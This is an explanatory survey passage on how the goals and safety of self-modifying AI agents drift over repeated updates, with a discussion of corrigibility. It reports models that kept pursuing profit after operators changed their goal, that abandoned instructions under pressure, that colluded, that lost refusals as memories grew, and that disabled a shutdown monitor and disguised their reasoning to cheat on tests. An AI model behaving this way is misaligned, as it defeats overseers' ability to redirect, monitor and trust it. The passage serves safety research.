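Critics of the argument for goal preservation object that an agent can't protect its goals by checking each new idea before adopting it. To know how a new understanding would affect its goals, the agent would have to reason as if it already had that understanding, and then it would have nothing left to learn. If it refused every change whose effect on its goals it couldn't foresee, it would have to stop learning altogether.

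The objection is right that an agent can't predict all its future conclusions, but the agent can know something about the process that will produce them. A programmer can write a program to compute the trillionth digit of pi and be confident that it will give the right answer without knowing the digit. Likewise, the diamond maximiser can't foresee a question about carbon-14 before it knows about neutrons, but it can decide in advance how to handle such questions. It could keep a record of its old model and goal, compare the possible translations, and ask its designers when these lead to different plans. The recommendation on LessWrong is to ask in such cases instead of aiming for an average of the possible meanings.

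The comparison with pi is imperfect because a translation, unlike a digit of pi, may not have one right value. An agent that protects the way it revises its goals therefore has some assurance about how they will change, but not about which goals it will end up with.

This process also has to keep working. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls an agent teachable if it can still absorb corrections, new constraints and new goals after any series of self-modifications it is allowed to make. The paper describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and edits itself so that the corrections count for less. If each edit halved their weight, a correction would have less than a thousandth of its original effect after ten edits. The paper includes a small artificial experiment with this pattern but doesn't claim to have shown it in deployed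 systems.

### When self-improvement undermines learning

An agent may also lose the ability to learn reliably as a side effect of improving itself. It accepts a change because doing so improves its results on the evidence it has, but the same change may destroy the conditions that make evidence a reliable guide. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this conflict the utility-learning tension.

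In their example, an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree 1 can cut the line at only one point. Each increase in degree allows another cut, and the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its results. But a polynomial of degree 49 can fit any labelling of 50 numbers. If the agent has only 50 examples, a perfect score on them gives it no reason to expect to label the next number correctly.

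The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can fit however someone labels them. For polynomials of degree *d* it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the family *G* of all the rules that an agent could ever reach by its own self-modifications. Their main theorem is that reliable learning remains possible if and only if

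VC(*G*) ≤ *K* for some finite number *K*.

Here, reliable learning means that some fixed number of examples is enough for the agent to get close to the best rule in *G*, with high probability, whatever the source of the examples. The agent needs more examples for a larger *K*. If there is no such *K*, no fixed number of examples is enough for every source.

The condition applies to the whole trajectory, so checking each version separately can't establish it. Suppose each version of an agent contains only one rule, and so has a VC dimension of zero, the lowest possible. If the agent can reach infinitely many versions, their rules together may still be able to fit any set of labels.

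The proof applies a classical theorem of learning theory to *G* and concerns the worst case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn much better than such theorems suggest. They also assume that the examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of an agent acting in the world. They prove that an agent can keep expanding without limit if its utility function directly rewards flexibility and it can always find a more flexible version that fits its evidence at least as well. An agent without such a reward can also expand too far unless something limits its growth.

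Their remedy is a gate with two tests. The first requires a new version to do better than the old one on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely error in each score and τ is a chosen margin. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the new version's measured error rate must be at least 5 points lower. Even if validation overstates the old version's error rate by 2 points and understates the new version's by 2, the new version is still at least 1 point better. The second test requires every rule the new version can express to belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is at most *K*.

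Because the family is fixed, one bound covers every version the gate could accept, so the same validation data can serve for any number of updates. The statistical machine of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, has to use part of a risk budget on each confirmation test. But a fixed family also means that improvement must end. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30 percent and the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10 percent, it can make at most 20 improvements of 1 percentage point each.

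These results are about accuracy, but they matter for goals because an agent may have to learn what its goals refer to. Suppose designers correct a paperclip maker with 50 examples of what does and doesn't count as a paperclip. If the agent is flexible enough to fit any 50 labels, it can agree with every correction and still be wrong about what counts as a paperclip in other cases. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* warns that an agent may treat corrections as isolated exceptions in this way. A limit on flexibility guards against this problem, but not against the opposite one the paper also warns of, in which an agent simplifies itself until it can no longer represent a concept such as consent, so that no correction can teach it.

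The gate must also stay in place. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may have a reason to weaken it, so the gate needs protection, and whatever protects it needs protection too. They suggest permitting only changes to the gate that preserve the same limit on *G*, but don't claim to have solved the problem.

### Should goals stay fixed at all?

If designers can't state a goal that covers everything an agent will learn, perhaps they shouldn't try to give it a fixed one. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* (2022) argues that there is a substantial probability that the aims of artificial general intelligences would fundamentally change during their lifetimes. Designers would then need to create a "meta-function" that guides the developing aims to an equilibrium where the agent behaves in line with human values.

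There is a good case for letting an agent's goals change as it learns. Every fixed goal is limited by what its designers knew when they wrote it. Designers who knew nothing of atomic nuclei would surely want their diamond maximiser to revise its idea of carbon, and few adults would want to be bound for life by the moral views they held at ten. On this view, a change of goals is a failure only if it happens in a bad way, such as by accident or manipulation.

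But someone still has to say which ways are good. The meta-function needs a standard for judging the result, since reaching an equilibrium isn't enough and the urn reaches one too. The agent has to keep that standard while everything else about it changes. If the standard refers to human values, the agent may have to translate "human" and "values" whenever its model changes. The revision process then has much the same problem as the fixed goal it replaced. It may still be easier to preserve, because a rule such as "ask the designers when in doubt" depends on fewer concepts than a full account of what people care about, and lets the designers correct mistakes.

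A more pessimistic version of the argument is that few interpretations of a goal would last in any case. In *Phase Stability and Interaction*, a self-published paper that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, McFadzean (2025) asks which interpretations survive when an agent makes only admissible changes to its concepts. He classifies them as stable, unstable, or metastable, which means they last for a while and then collapse. His preliminary view is that most are metastable or unstable. One reason is that learning often removes distinctions. A paperclip maker might save effort by no longer distinguishing paperclips from other bent wire, because the difference had never affected its work.

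McFadzean's classification is a conjecture and doesn't show how common such collapses would be. But the paperclip maker's simplification would be easy to miss, because the agent would pass every test that used only ordinary wire and paperclips. The effects would appear only when the agent found an easier way to bend wire into some other shape.

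## What happens to AI systems that keep changing?

The arguments so far show how a changing agent could lose its goals, but not how often this happens. Researchers have begun to measure this in AI agents built on language models. The question matters in practice because companies already use such agents to develop new ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its own models rated Claude as leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision.

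These agents can change in several places. During a task, an agent reads its context, a growing record of what it has seen and done that normally disappears when the task ends. It may also keep files for later tasks, such as memories, tools and instructions to itself. Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. An agent may be stable in one of these places and drift in another.

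### Would a model revise its goals if it examined them?

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for signs of instability in models that hadn't yet changed. They began by observing that an agent on a long task has to drop plans that aren't working. Ideally, it would reconsider any part of its plan whenever doing so would change what it does next. But an agent that always followed this rule would also reconsider its highest goals. If it had kept those goals only because it had never examined them, it could lose them as it got better at planning.

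Lucassen and colleagues tested how closely real models follow the rule by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 quadratic equations that are unsuitable for factoring and telling them to start by factoring. They recorded when each model switched to the quadratic formula, and also interrupted it at intervals to ask whether it should switch. They also tested whether the two models had stable preferences. They found that larger and more capable models were more likely to reconsider their plans at the right time and had less stable preferences.

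These evaluations were described as preliminary, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The experiments on newer models mostly test whether an agent keeps to a goal or safety rule that someone else has given it. Good results on these tests don't show that a model would keep its own preferences if it examined them.

### Drift within one long task

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives first, gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that pushed it towards the competing goal of higher profits, but none contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

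The main drift score is the share of available money that the agent put into suitable stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. If the agent put 80 percent into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 different random seeds. When the goal was profit, the four models they tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 simulated quarters. When the goal was to cut emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

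The method exaggerates small amounts of drift because it counts any movement in the right direction as zero. If an agent scored 0.1 in half its runs and would have scored −0.1 in the others, its average would be 0.05, despite no overall tendency to drift. But this can't explain a score of 0.93. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt nearly eliminated the drift and was simpler than using a new model. The sentences told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

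The agents had more trouble in another test, where the system prompt told them to pursue profits temporarily and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit-seeking detour of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some with detours of 64 quarters, though in the hardest tests it was slightly slow to sell stocks it had bought during the detour.

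Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. If so, existing drift makes further drift more likely, as it does when the growth factor *r* is above 1. Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

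*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score is the share of the fund held in the wrong stocks at a given moment, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. Uninvested money counts at half its value. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but every newer model stayed at or very near zero for all 30 quarters. All the models had the same strongly worded instructions, so the wording alone can't explain the difference.

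The newer models were less stable when Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them manage the fund for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, usually further than GPT-4o mini had. Models that write out their reasoning before they act did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the record included a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 did so. The other models generally invested new money correctly but failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held.

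The first of these handovers used the record of a single run, and an inherited record had a quite different effect in a second simulation, about emergency room patients. The result still matters because a new agent that continues its predecessor's work will often start by reading the predecessor's records, and may copy a mistake that it would not have made itself.

Resistance to drift can also be a fault. In a further experiment, Menon and colleagues gave each model the goal of profit for 15 quarters, then changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. Such an agent would score well on a test of whether it keeps its first goal, but its operators could not redirect it.

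*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied programming instead of investment. The agents received 12 requests in random order, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. Some runs included code comments in favour of the opposite value. Three models each did every version of the test ten times, with and without these comments.

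When the instruction favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but had broken it in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Drift in the opposite direction was much less common. For example, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often abandoned an instruction to keep full user records when comments argued for privacy, but almost never abandoned an instruction to protect privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, however, drifted away from privacy under pressure.

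Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more readily towards values they already hold strongly. Whether such a change counts as drift depends on which starting point the experimenter measures from. GPT-5 mini moved away from the goal in its instructions, but it may have moved back towards the values its developers had probably trained into it.

### Agents that rewrite their memory, tools or workflow

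Drift within a task ends with the task unless the agent saves something from it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that do. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software problems and storing the strategies that worked. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4 percent with the stored strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

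Another experiment followed a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten queries give only a rough measurement, but an evaluator who stopped at round 50 would have seen no sign of the collapse.

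Shao and colleagues also let an automatic method redesign a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The final workflow generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was sometimes the most dangerous. As with the two types of update that were each stable alone, examining the parts separately could not have revealed the problem.

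Their results on tools are harder to interpret as drift. Agents built on eight models wrote a tool for one task, then reused it, or a procedure based on it, in a riskier task. On average, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In many of these cases the tool was already insecure when the agent wrote it, so saving it preserved the fault and gave it more chances to do damage.

Stored experience makes the context longer, and a longer context might by itself make a model less careful. A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule this out, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored experience only from harmless tasks. For comparison, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded.

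| Model | Before storing experience | With stored experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues explain that records of successful harmless tasks show an agent how to act but not when to refuse. Retrieving more of these records at once made GPT-4o less safe. When the agents also stored examples of refusals, they carried out fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

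Some of the change probably has nothing to do with goals. The researchers examined cases in which an agent had become unsafe and found that it had sometimes just learned the right output format from stored experience. It had already been trying to carry out the harmful request but couldn't until it learned the format. This was the main cause of 38.9 percent of such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a household simulation.

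In the same household simulation, Zhao and colleagues tested seven models every 20 steps as their memories grew. The rate of harmful actions rose quickly and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. Under the drift model, levelling off would suggest a restoring force, but safety kept declining in separate runs of more than 800 steps, so the plateau may not have been permanent.

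In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained habit survives experience that seems to make it unnecessary. They trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool when solving mathematics problems. The model then solved up to five rounds of easy problems that didn't require the tool, and kept the results in its context. In the version trained with a method called GRPO, tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent, and accuracy from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. The untrained version's accuracy fell less, from 54.8 to 50.3 percent.

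The GRPO version's drop in tool use on hard problems seems more likely to be a habit carried over from easy problems than the shift towards self-interested behaviour that Han and colleagues describe. Under their scoring, using the tool reduced the reward by 0.5 units more than reasoning without it, and a correct answer to a hard problem added 5 units. Using the tool less raised the model's reward by about 0.2 units per hard problem, but its drop in accuracy lowered the reward by about 0.7. A model acting to maximise its reward would have kept using the tool.

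In a second experiment, eight copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent if enough copies colluded and shrank by 20 percent if too few did. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds, even among models that Han and colleagues had trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged further attempts. The same kind of learning can therefore weaken or reinforce a trained rule, depending on what happens to the first agents that break it.

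*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between changing and unchanging agents. Its agents act as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to linked emails, calendars, and health and financial records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first does five ordinary tasks, during which it may rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. It then takes five safety tests, during which it can't make further changes. An otherwise identical agent that can't rewrite anything takes the same tests.

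The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. In nearly every setting, the changing agents completed more of the later tasks. They also failed safety tests that the unchanging agents passed. In one example, an agent wrote itself an instruction that was useful for its current task but later led it to disclose access information that the recipient didn't need.

These results show that useful updates can cause later failures, but not how often they do. Das and colleagues kept only safety tests that the unchanging agent initially passed, then revised them up to five times in search of a version that the changing agent would fail. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the unchanging agent's clean record partly reflects how the researchers chose the tests.

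Some changes outlast the conditions that produced them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The researchers added tasks that worked only if the program skipped a standard security check on websites. The system then added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

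An operator who finds the cause can sometimes undo the damage. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, leading models often acted against the interests of users or the business when their memory held customer histories written by the researchers, but never without those histories. Deleting the memory would therefore have restored safe behaviour, but it would also have removed anything useful the agent had learned. A less drastic fix, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still well below the original 99.4 percent.

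### Models trained again and again

Changes to a model's weights are harder to undo selectively, because no separate file contains what the model has learned. Most of the evidence concerns a single round of fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of material. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which one pass through harmless training data made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B more likely to comply with harmful requests.

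*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) explains this as a kind of forgetting. A model's refusals depend on certain weights, and training on a new task may alter those weights because nothing in the new task requires the model to refuse. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training is also shallow, mainly affecting the first few words of a response. It also reports that models tend to return to their behaviour from before safety training when trained further, and that larger models do so more strongly.

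If one round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, several might weaken it further. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warns that every round carries this risk, even when the data are harmless. But according to *SafeAnchor*, existing defences had addressed only training on a single task, not the cumulative effect of training on several in a row.

Shao and colleagues tracked safety more closely in models that generate their own training problems. They trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 for 200 steps and, every ten steps, measured how safely the models responded to harmful requests. Safety declined gradually over the whole run, whereas the customer service agent had collapsed suddenly. Another self-trained agent, which operates a computer, lost its caution about phishing websites and carried out harmful instructions it had previously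 refused.

The researchers then gave one of the self-trained models a short course of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. This suggests that adding safety training at the end may be less effective than preventing the loss, though the intervention was too light to show that the loss was permanent.

A fall in safety after training could come from the training itself or from the particular data. Separating these causes requires another model that gets the same amount of training on different data. Wang and others made such a comparison in a 2026 paper, separate from the one on the utility-learning tension. Starting from the same Llama 3.1-8B model, they ran three updates on either real news or model-generated text and measured political bias, which grew more with the generated text. Three updates are few, but the comparison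 shows that a model's output can cause drift when it is used in later training.

Repeated training can also make a model safer. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes ReSI, a method that Zheng and colleagues tested on four models in 2026. In each round, ReSI accepts the candidate with the largest gain in safety, provided that the candidate still helps with harmless requests and follows instructions well enough. Both requirements are set relative to the *initial* model, so a series of small losses can't lower the standard. However, the models went through only one to three accepted rounds, and the training aimed at safety from the start. It is unclear whether this protection would work over many updates aimed at greater ability.

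### What would a decisive experiment need?

To test directly whether acceptable changes add up to a serious loss, an experiment would need many updates that had each passed a test, a comparison of later versions with the original, and a parallel run without the updates.

Steady drift and accelerating drift look almost the same over the first few updates, so a long series is needed to tell them apart. A long series can also reveal a sudden change like the one at round 60. The series has to consist of *accepted* updates, because an agent that absorbs every experience automatically provides little evidence about whether testing each change first would have protected it.

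The tests that compare later versions of an agent with the original must stay the same as the agent changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports a study by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which systems that wrote their own tests could keep getting favourable results on them while doing worse on hidden tests. The survey therefore recommends testing the initial, intermediate and final versions on the same tasks, and withholding these results from the process that proposes improvements. If an intermediate version violates a safety requirement, the whole series should count as a failure even if the final version passes.

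Comparing the updated agent with an unchanged copy run in parallel shows which changes came from the updates. The unchanged copy needs to be tested repeatedly, because its score also varies from one test to the next. The updated agent needs several independent runs too, because a process like Pólya's urn can take any one agent far from where it began, even if the average across runs stays the same.

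Several experiments have some of these features:

| Experiment | Longest series of changes | Comparison | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored experience (Zhao and colleagues) | Over 800 steps | Starting agent, and longer instructions | The agent stores experience without a test |
| Self-training (Shao and colleagues) | 200 training steps | Starting model | No test before each step |
| Personal assistants (Das and colleagues) | Five tasks | Identical agent without updates | Few updates, and tests chosen to find failures |
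| Safety training (ReSI) | Three accepted rounds | Starting model | Few updates |
| Self-rewriting agents (Hyperagents) | 100 search rounds | Version with a fixed improvement procedure | The comparison measures ability |

None of these studies has all of these features. The study by Zhao and colleagues comes closest in length and in trying to isolate the cause, while ReSI has the most suitable test for each update. The trial of the Statistical Gödel Machine on real learning also tested updates before accepting them, but it involved only two decisions. Studies of systems that revise how they improve themselves fall further short. A review by Chen and colleagues (2026), cited in the same survey, found 26 studies that claimed to improve an improvement procedure, but only four compared the old and new procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets.

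Even a long, well-controlled series of experiments would need a better measure of goals. Most of these experiments count refusals, harmful actions or investments, which can change because an agent has become more capable, even if its goals have not changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's formatting problem shows how easily this can happen. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by teaching a copy of the original agent what its successor has learned. The copy would be a rough stand-in for the imaginary agent in the earlier test for changed goals.

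## What pulls a changing agent away from its goals, and what pulls it back?

Experiments have found several kinds of drift in AI agents, but they don't show whether the drift would continue. In the simplest model, that depends on whether each update reduces or increases the existing drift. Several writers have described forces that could erode an agent's goals over many updates, and others have proposed ways to restore them.

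### What survives a long chain of successors?

Suppose an AI system comes out of training with a thousand loosely held values, one of which is a real concern for people. It designs a successor, which designs another, and so on. According to one account of value drift, from online discussions of AI alignment, only the traits every successor needs will survive many generations.

In a chain of agents where each builds the next, every agent except the last must have been willing to build a successor. Later agents will also tend to want intelligence and resources, whatever else they value, because these help with almost any goal. Concern for people isn't supported in either way. Each successor may understand it a little differently, and once the agents are powerful enough, nothing outside them can push them back towards it. Even if it had a 98 percent chance of passing from each agent to the next,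 it would survive 100 successors only about 13 percent of the time.

An agent designing its successor could leave out a value without meaning to, because it may use only some of its values in the process. People who care about fun often leave it out when they write moral philosophy, since they feel they have to justify every thought. A few strong values may also determine the design, without being served by preserving the rest. Other values may depend on a way of thinking that the successor doesn't share.

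According to the argument from present goals, an agent that cares about people would refuse to build a successor that doesn't. That is possible on this account, but the agent might instead mistake the change in its goals for moral progress, or notice it and be unable to stop, like an addict who wants to quit.

The account's assumption that a lost value never comes back is one of its weaker points. Suppose the agents keep a record of the first agent's values, and a designer who lacks one of them has an even chance of restoring it from the record. With the same 2 percent risk of loss, about 96 percent of agents far down the chain would care about people.

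### Competition between agents

An agent's goals could also disappear because agents with other goals do better. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, uses this idea to argue against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The essay denies that a mind that keeps improving itself would probably stay committed to a goal as simple as making paperclips, though it accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality.

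The essay's main reason is that commitment to a fixed goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. An agent committed to making paperclips has to preserve its idea of a paperclip through every change in its understanding of physics, and reject modifications that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake has neither constraint, so the essay predicts that competition will favour agents that pursue greater intelligence as an end, though not that they will be kind to people.

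Even a slight handicap could eventually decide the outcome. If two agents start at the same size and one grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 9.9 percent, the faster one will be about 2.5 times as large after 1,000 years and almost 9,000 times as large after 10,000.

But it isn't clear that the paperclip maker has a handicap, since it can study physics and build computers as a way to make more paperclips. The essay grants this, but replies that it doesn't settle which kinds of motive survive over the long run. The essay offers no measurements, but says it would count against its view if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents optimising for intelligence.

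A commenter suggested that small programs that copy themselves using few resources and adopt useful mechanisms from one another might outcompete more intelligent ones, just as ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants can adapt.

Few people may hold the view that the essay argues against. The orthogonality thesis is usually a claim about which minds are possible, and someone can accept it without expecting a superintelligent paperclip maker to appear or to win. The essay is still relevant to the argument from present goals, which implies that a paperclip maker, once built, would have reason to remain one. But competition could defeat such an agent without making that argument wrong, because losing all its wire to a rival wouldn't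 change its goals.

Selection also requires competitors, and a single dominant agent might have none. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once one group is far ahead, no new technology is likely to favour a rival's values enough to overturn that lead. The 2026 essay accepts that an agent with a simple goal might win once and then lock in its position, and calls this the real crux. It answers that a dominant agent still has to watch for threats, repair itself and control its descendants. These tasks require intelligence, but an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips could develop that intelligence as a means to that goal.

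The agent's descendants may be a greater problem. If they differ from one another, selection can start again among them. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that biological evolution relies on copying errors, which digital systems can almost eliminate. But differences would still arise as copies learned from different experiences.

### A basin of attraction around correction

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves towards a particular end state. For example, suppose each update squares an agent's error. An error of 0.9 becomes 0.81, then 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. An error of 1.1 becomes 1.21, then 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21. Any error below 1 is inside the basin because it shrinks towards zero, while any error above 1 grows.

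Paul Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that agents willing to accept correction are in a broad basin of this kind. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps its overseers find and fix mistakes in it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. His argument compares two agents that both have a slightly wrong idea of what their overseer wants:

- An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its *own* preferences. It will therefore pass on its mistake, and later agents may add more.
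- A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It knows those only roughly, but it also knows that she would want its understanding of them to improve.

Suppose an agent that makes paperclips believes its owner would give up 0.1 paperclips for a staple, when she wouldn't give up any. If the agent is corrigible, it will check with her. If each update then reduces the existing error, the agent has a restoring force that pulls it back toward what she wants. Christiano compares such an agent to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

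Christiano warns that if an agent accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could turn the two into adversaries. He prefers an "act-based" agent, which follows the overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent shuts down when she presses the off button because she wants it to, and it doesn't need an accurate theory of her values to know this.

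Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as an unusual exception to goal preservation. Christiano expects this case to be typical of powerful AI, because overseers will have preferences about what their systems want.

Christiano calls his argument informal. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the ravine, and that an agent that learned corrigibility from examples might fail in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky worries that a system could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Others doubt that corrigibility is stable at all until someone works out how motives survive learning. An agent may also come to understand the concepts "correction" and "overseer" differently.

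*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critique from December 2025, describes the basin as an abstract picture of how engineers improve a design by testing it, finding and understanding problems, and making repairs. On this description, much of the pull towards the right goals comes from the engineers. A corrigible agent won't obstruct them, but it will still drift if they can't find the fault.

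### What if the overseer is wrong?

Wei Dai raises a different doubt in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), which treats the overseer and her AI as a single agent. If people can be mistaken about their own values, this combined agent starts with a distorted version of the overseer's true values. For example, she may give too much weight to a current ideology, prefer advisers who agree with her, or try new experiences without realising how they will change her.

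A corrigible AI could help her do all these things. Dai concludes that such an AI is safe only if human values have a basin of their own, so that people tend to correct their mistakes about what they value. But that would also help an AI that tried to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over that approach.

One commenter suggested that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. If people were careful enough, a process that looked for mistakes in its own reasoning might remove them faster than it introduced new ones. Dai doubted that people would be that careful. He gave what he called a generous estimate that the equivalent of three people were working full time on the relevant questions.

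Another commenter argued that a corrigible system at least avoids locking in its first guess about human values. Dai replied that the overseer's bad habits of reflection could lock in mistakes too. If a system had learned those habits explicitly, its designers might be able to inspect them and notice the danger.

A third commenter asked about the long run, in which people would correct the AI while the AI helped shape the society where the next generation grew up. Each step might look reasonable to the people alive at the time, yet the last generation could accept something the first would have rejected. Like Gandhi after several pills, the overseers would judge each change by standards that earlier changes had altered.

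Human oversight may be the most practical safeguard for systems with many competing goals, because nobody knows how those goals will settle over years of learning. If a system mainly follows instructions, people can watch for changes and reverse them. Such a system may also be easier to build than one that shares human values. But following instructions is itself a goal that has to stay stable alongside the others. And if several self-improving systems followed instructions, competing people would control them, which could be very dangerous.

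### Building a goal that accepts updates

Christiano relies on an agent that has learned what its overseer wants. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* instead starts with almost any goal and builds a version of it that leads the agent to accept updates.

In its main example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button some distance away disables these requests. If the designers forbid the robot to refuse shutdown, it will detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it will keep returning to the tile to trigger more requests.

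The transformation has three steps:

1. Let the robot refuse, at no cost, any update sent through an official channel. It then has no reason to spend effort on the button.
2. Calculate how good each action would be by the original goal if the robot refused all updates.
3. Reward the robot by that amount for the action it chooses, even if it accepts updates, and add a small bonus δ for accepting.

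The new reward for an action *a* is *Q*(*a*, refuse), plus δ if the robot accepts updates. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
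| Press the button first and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request to shut down. It receives its reward when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, and it gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by surviving or by tampering with its goal. Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same performance as the original until someone requests an update. The proof applies to goals that place no value on which goal the agent has.

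An extended version covers successors by penalising any action that creates an agent whose goal isn't corrigible in the same way. The penalty exceeds any possible gain from the action. Hudson assumes that the designers know which actions would create such agents, which is a strong assumption for a system that can create new agents in ways its designers didn't anticipate.

In a grid experiment on shutdown, agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. In a second experiment, on accepting a new goal, the transformation came closest to producing the intended behaviour, but giving large rewards for updates worked about as well.

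Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models had information that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their instructions set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, they did so 1 percent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to almost none.

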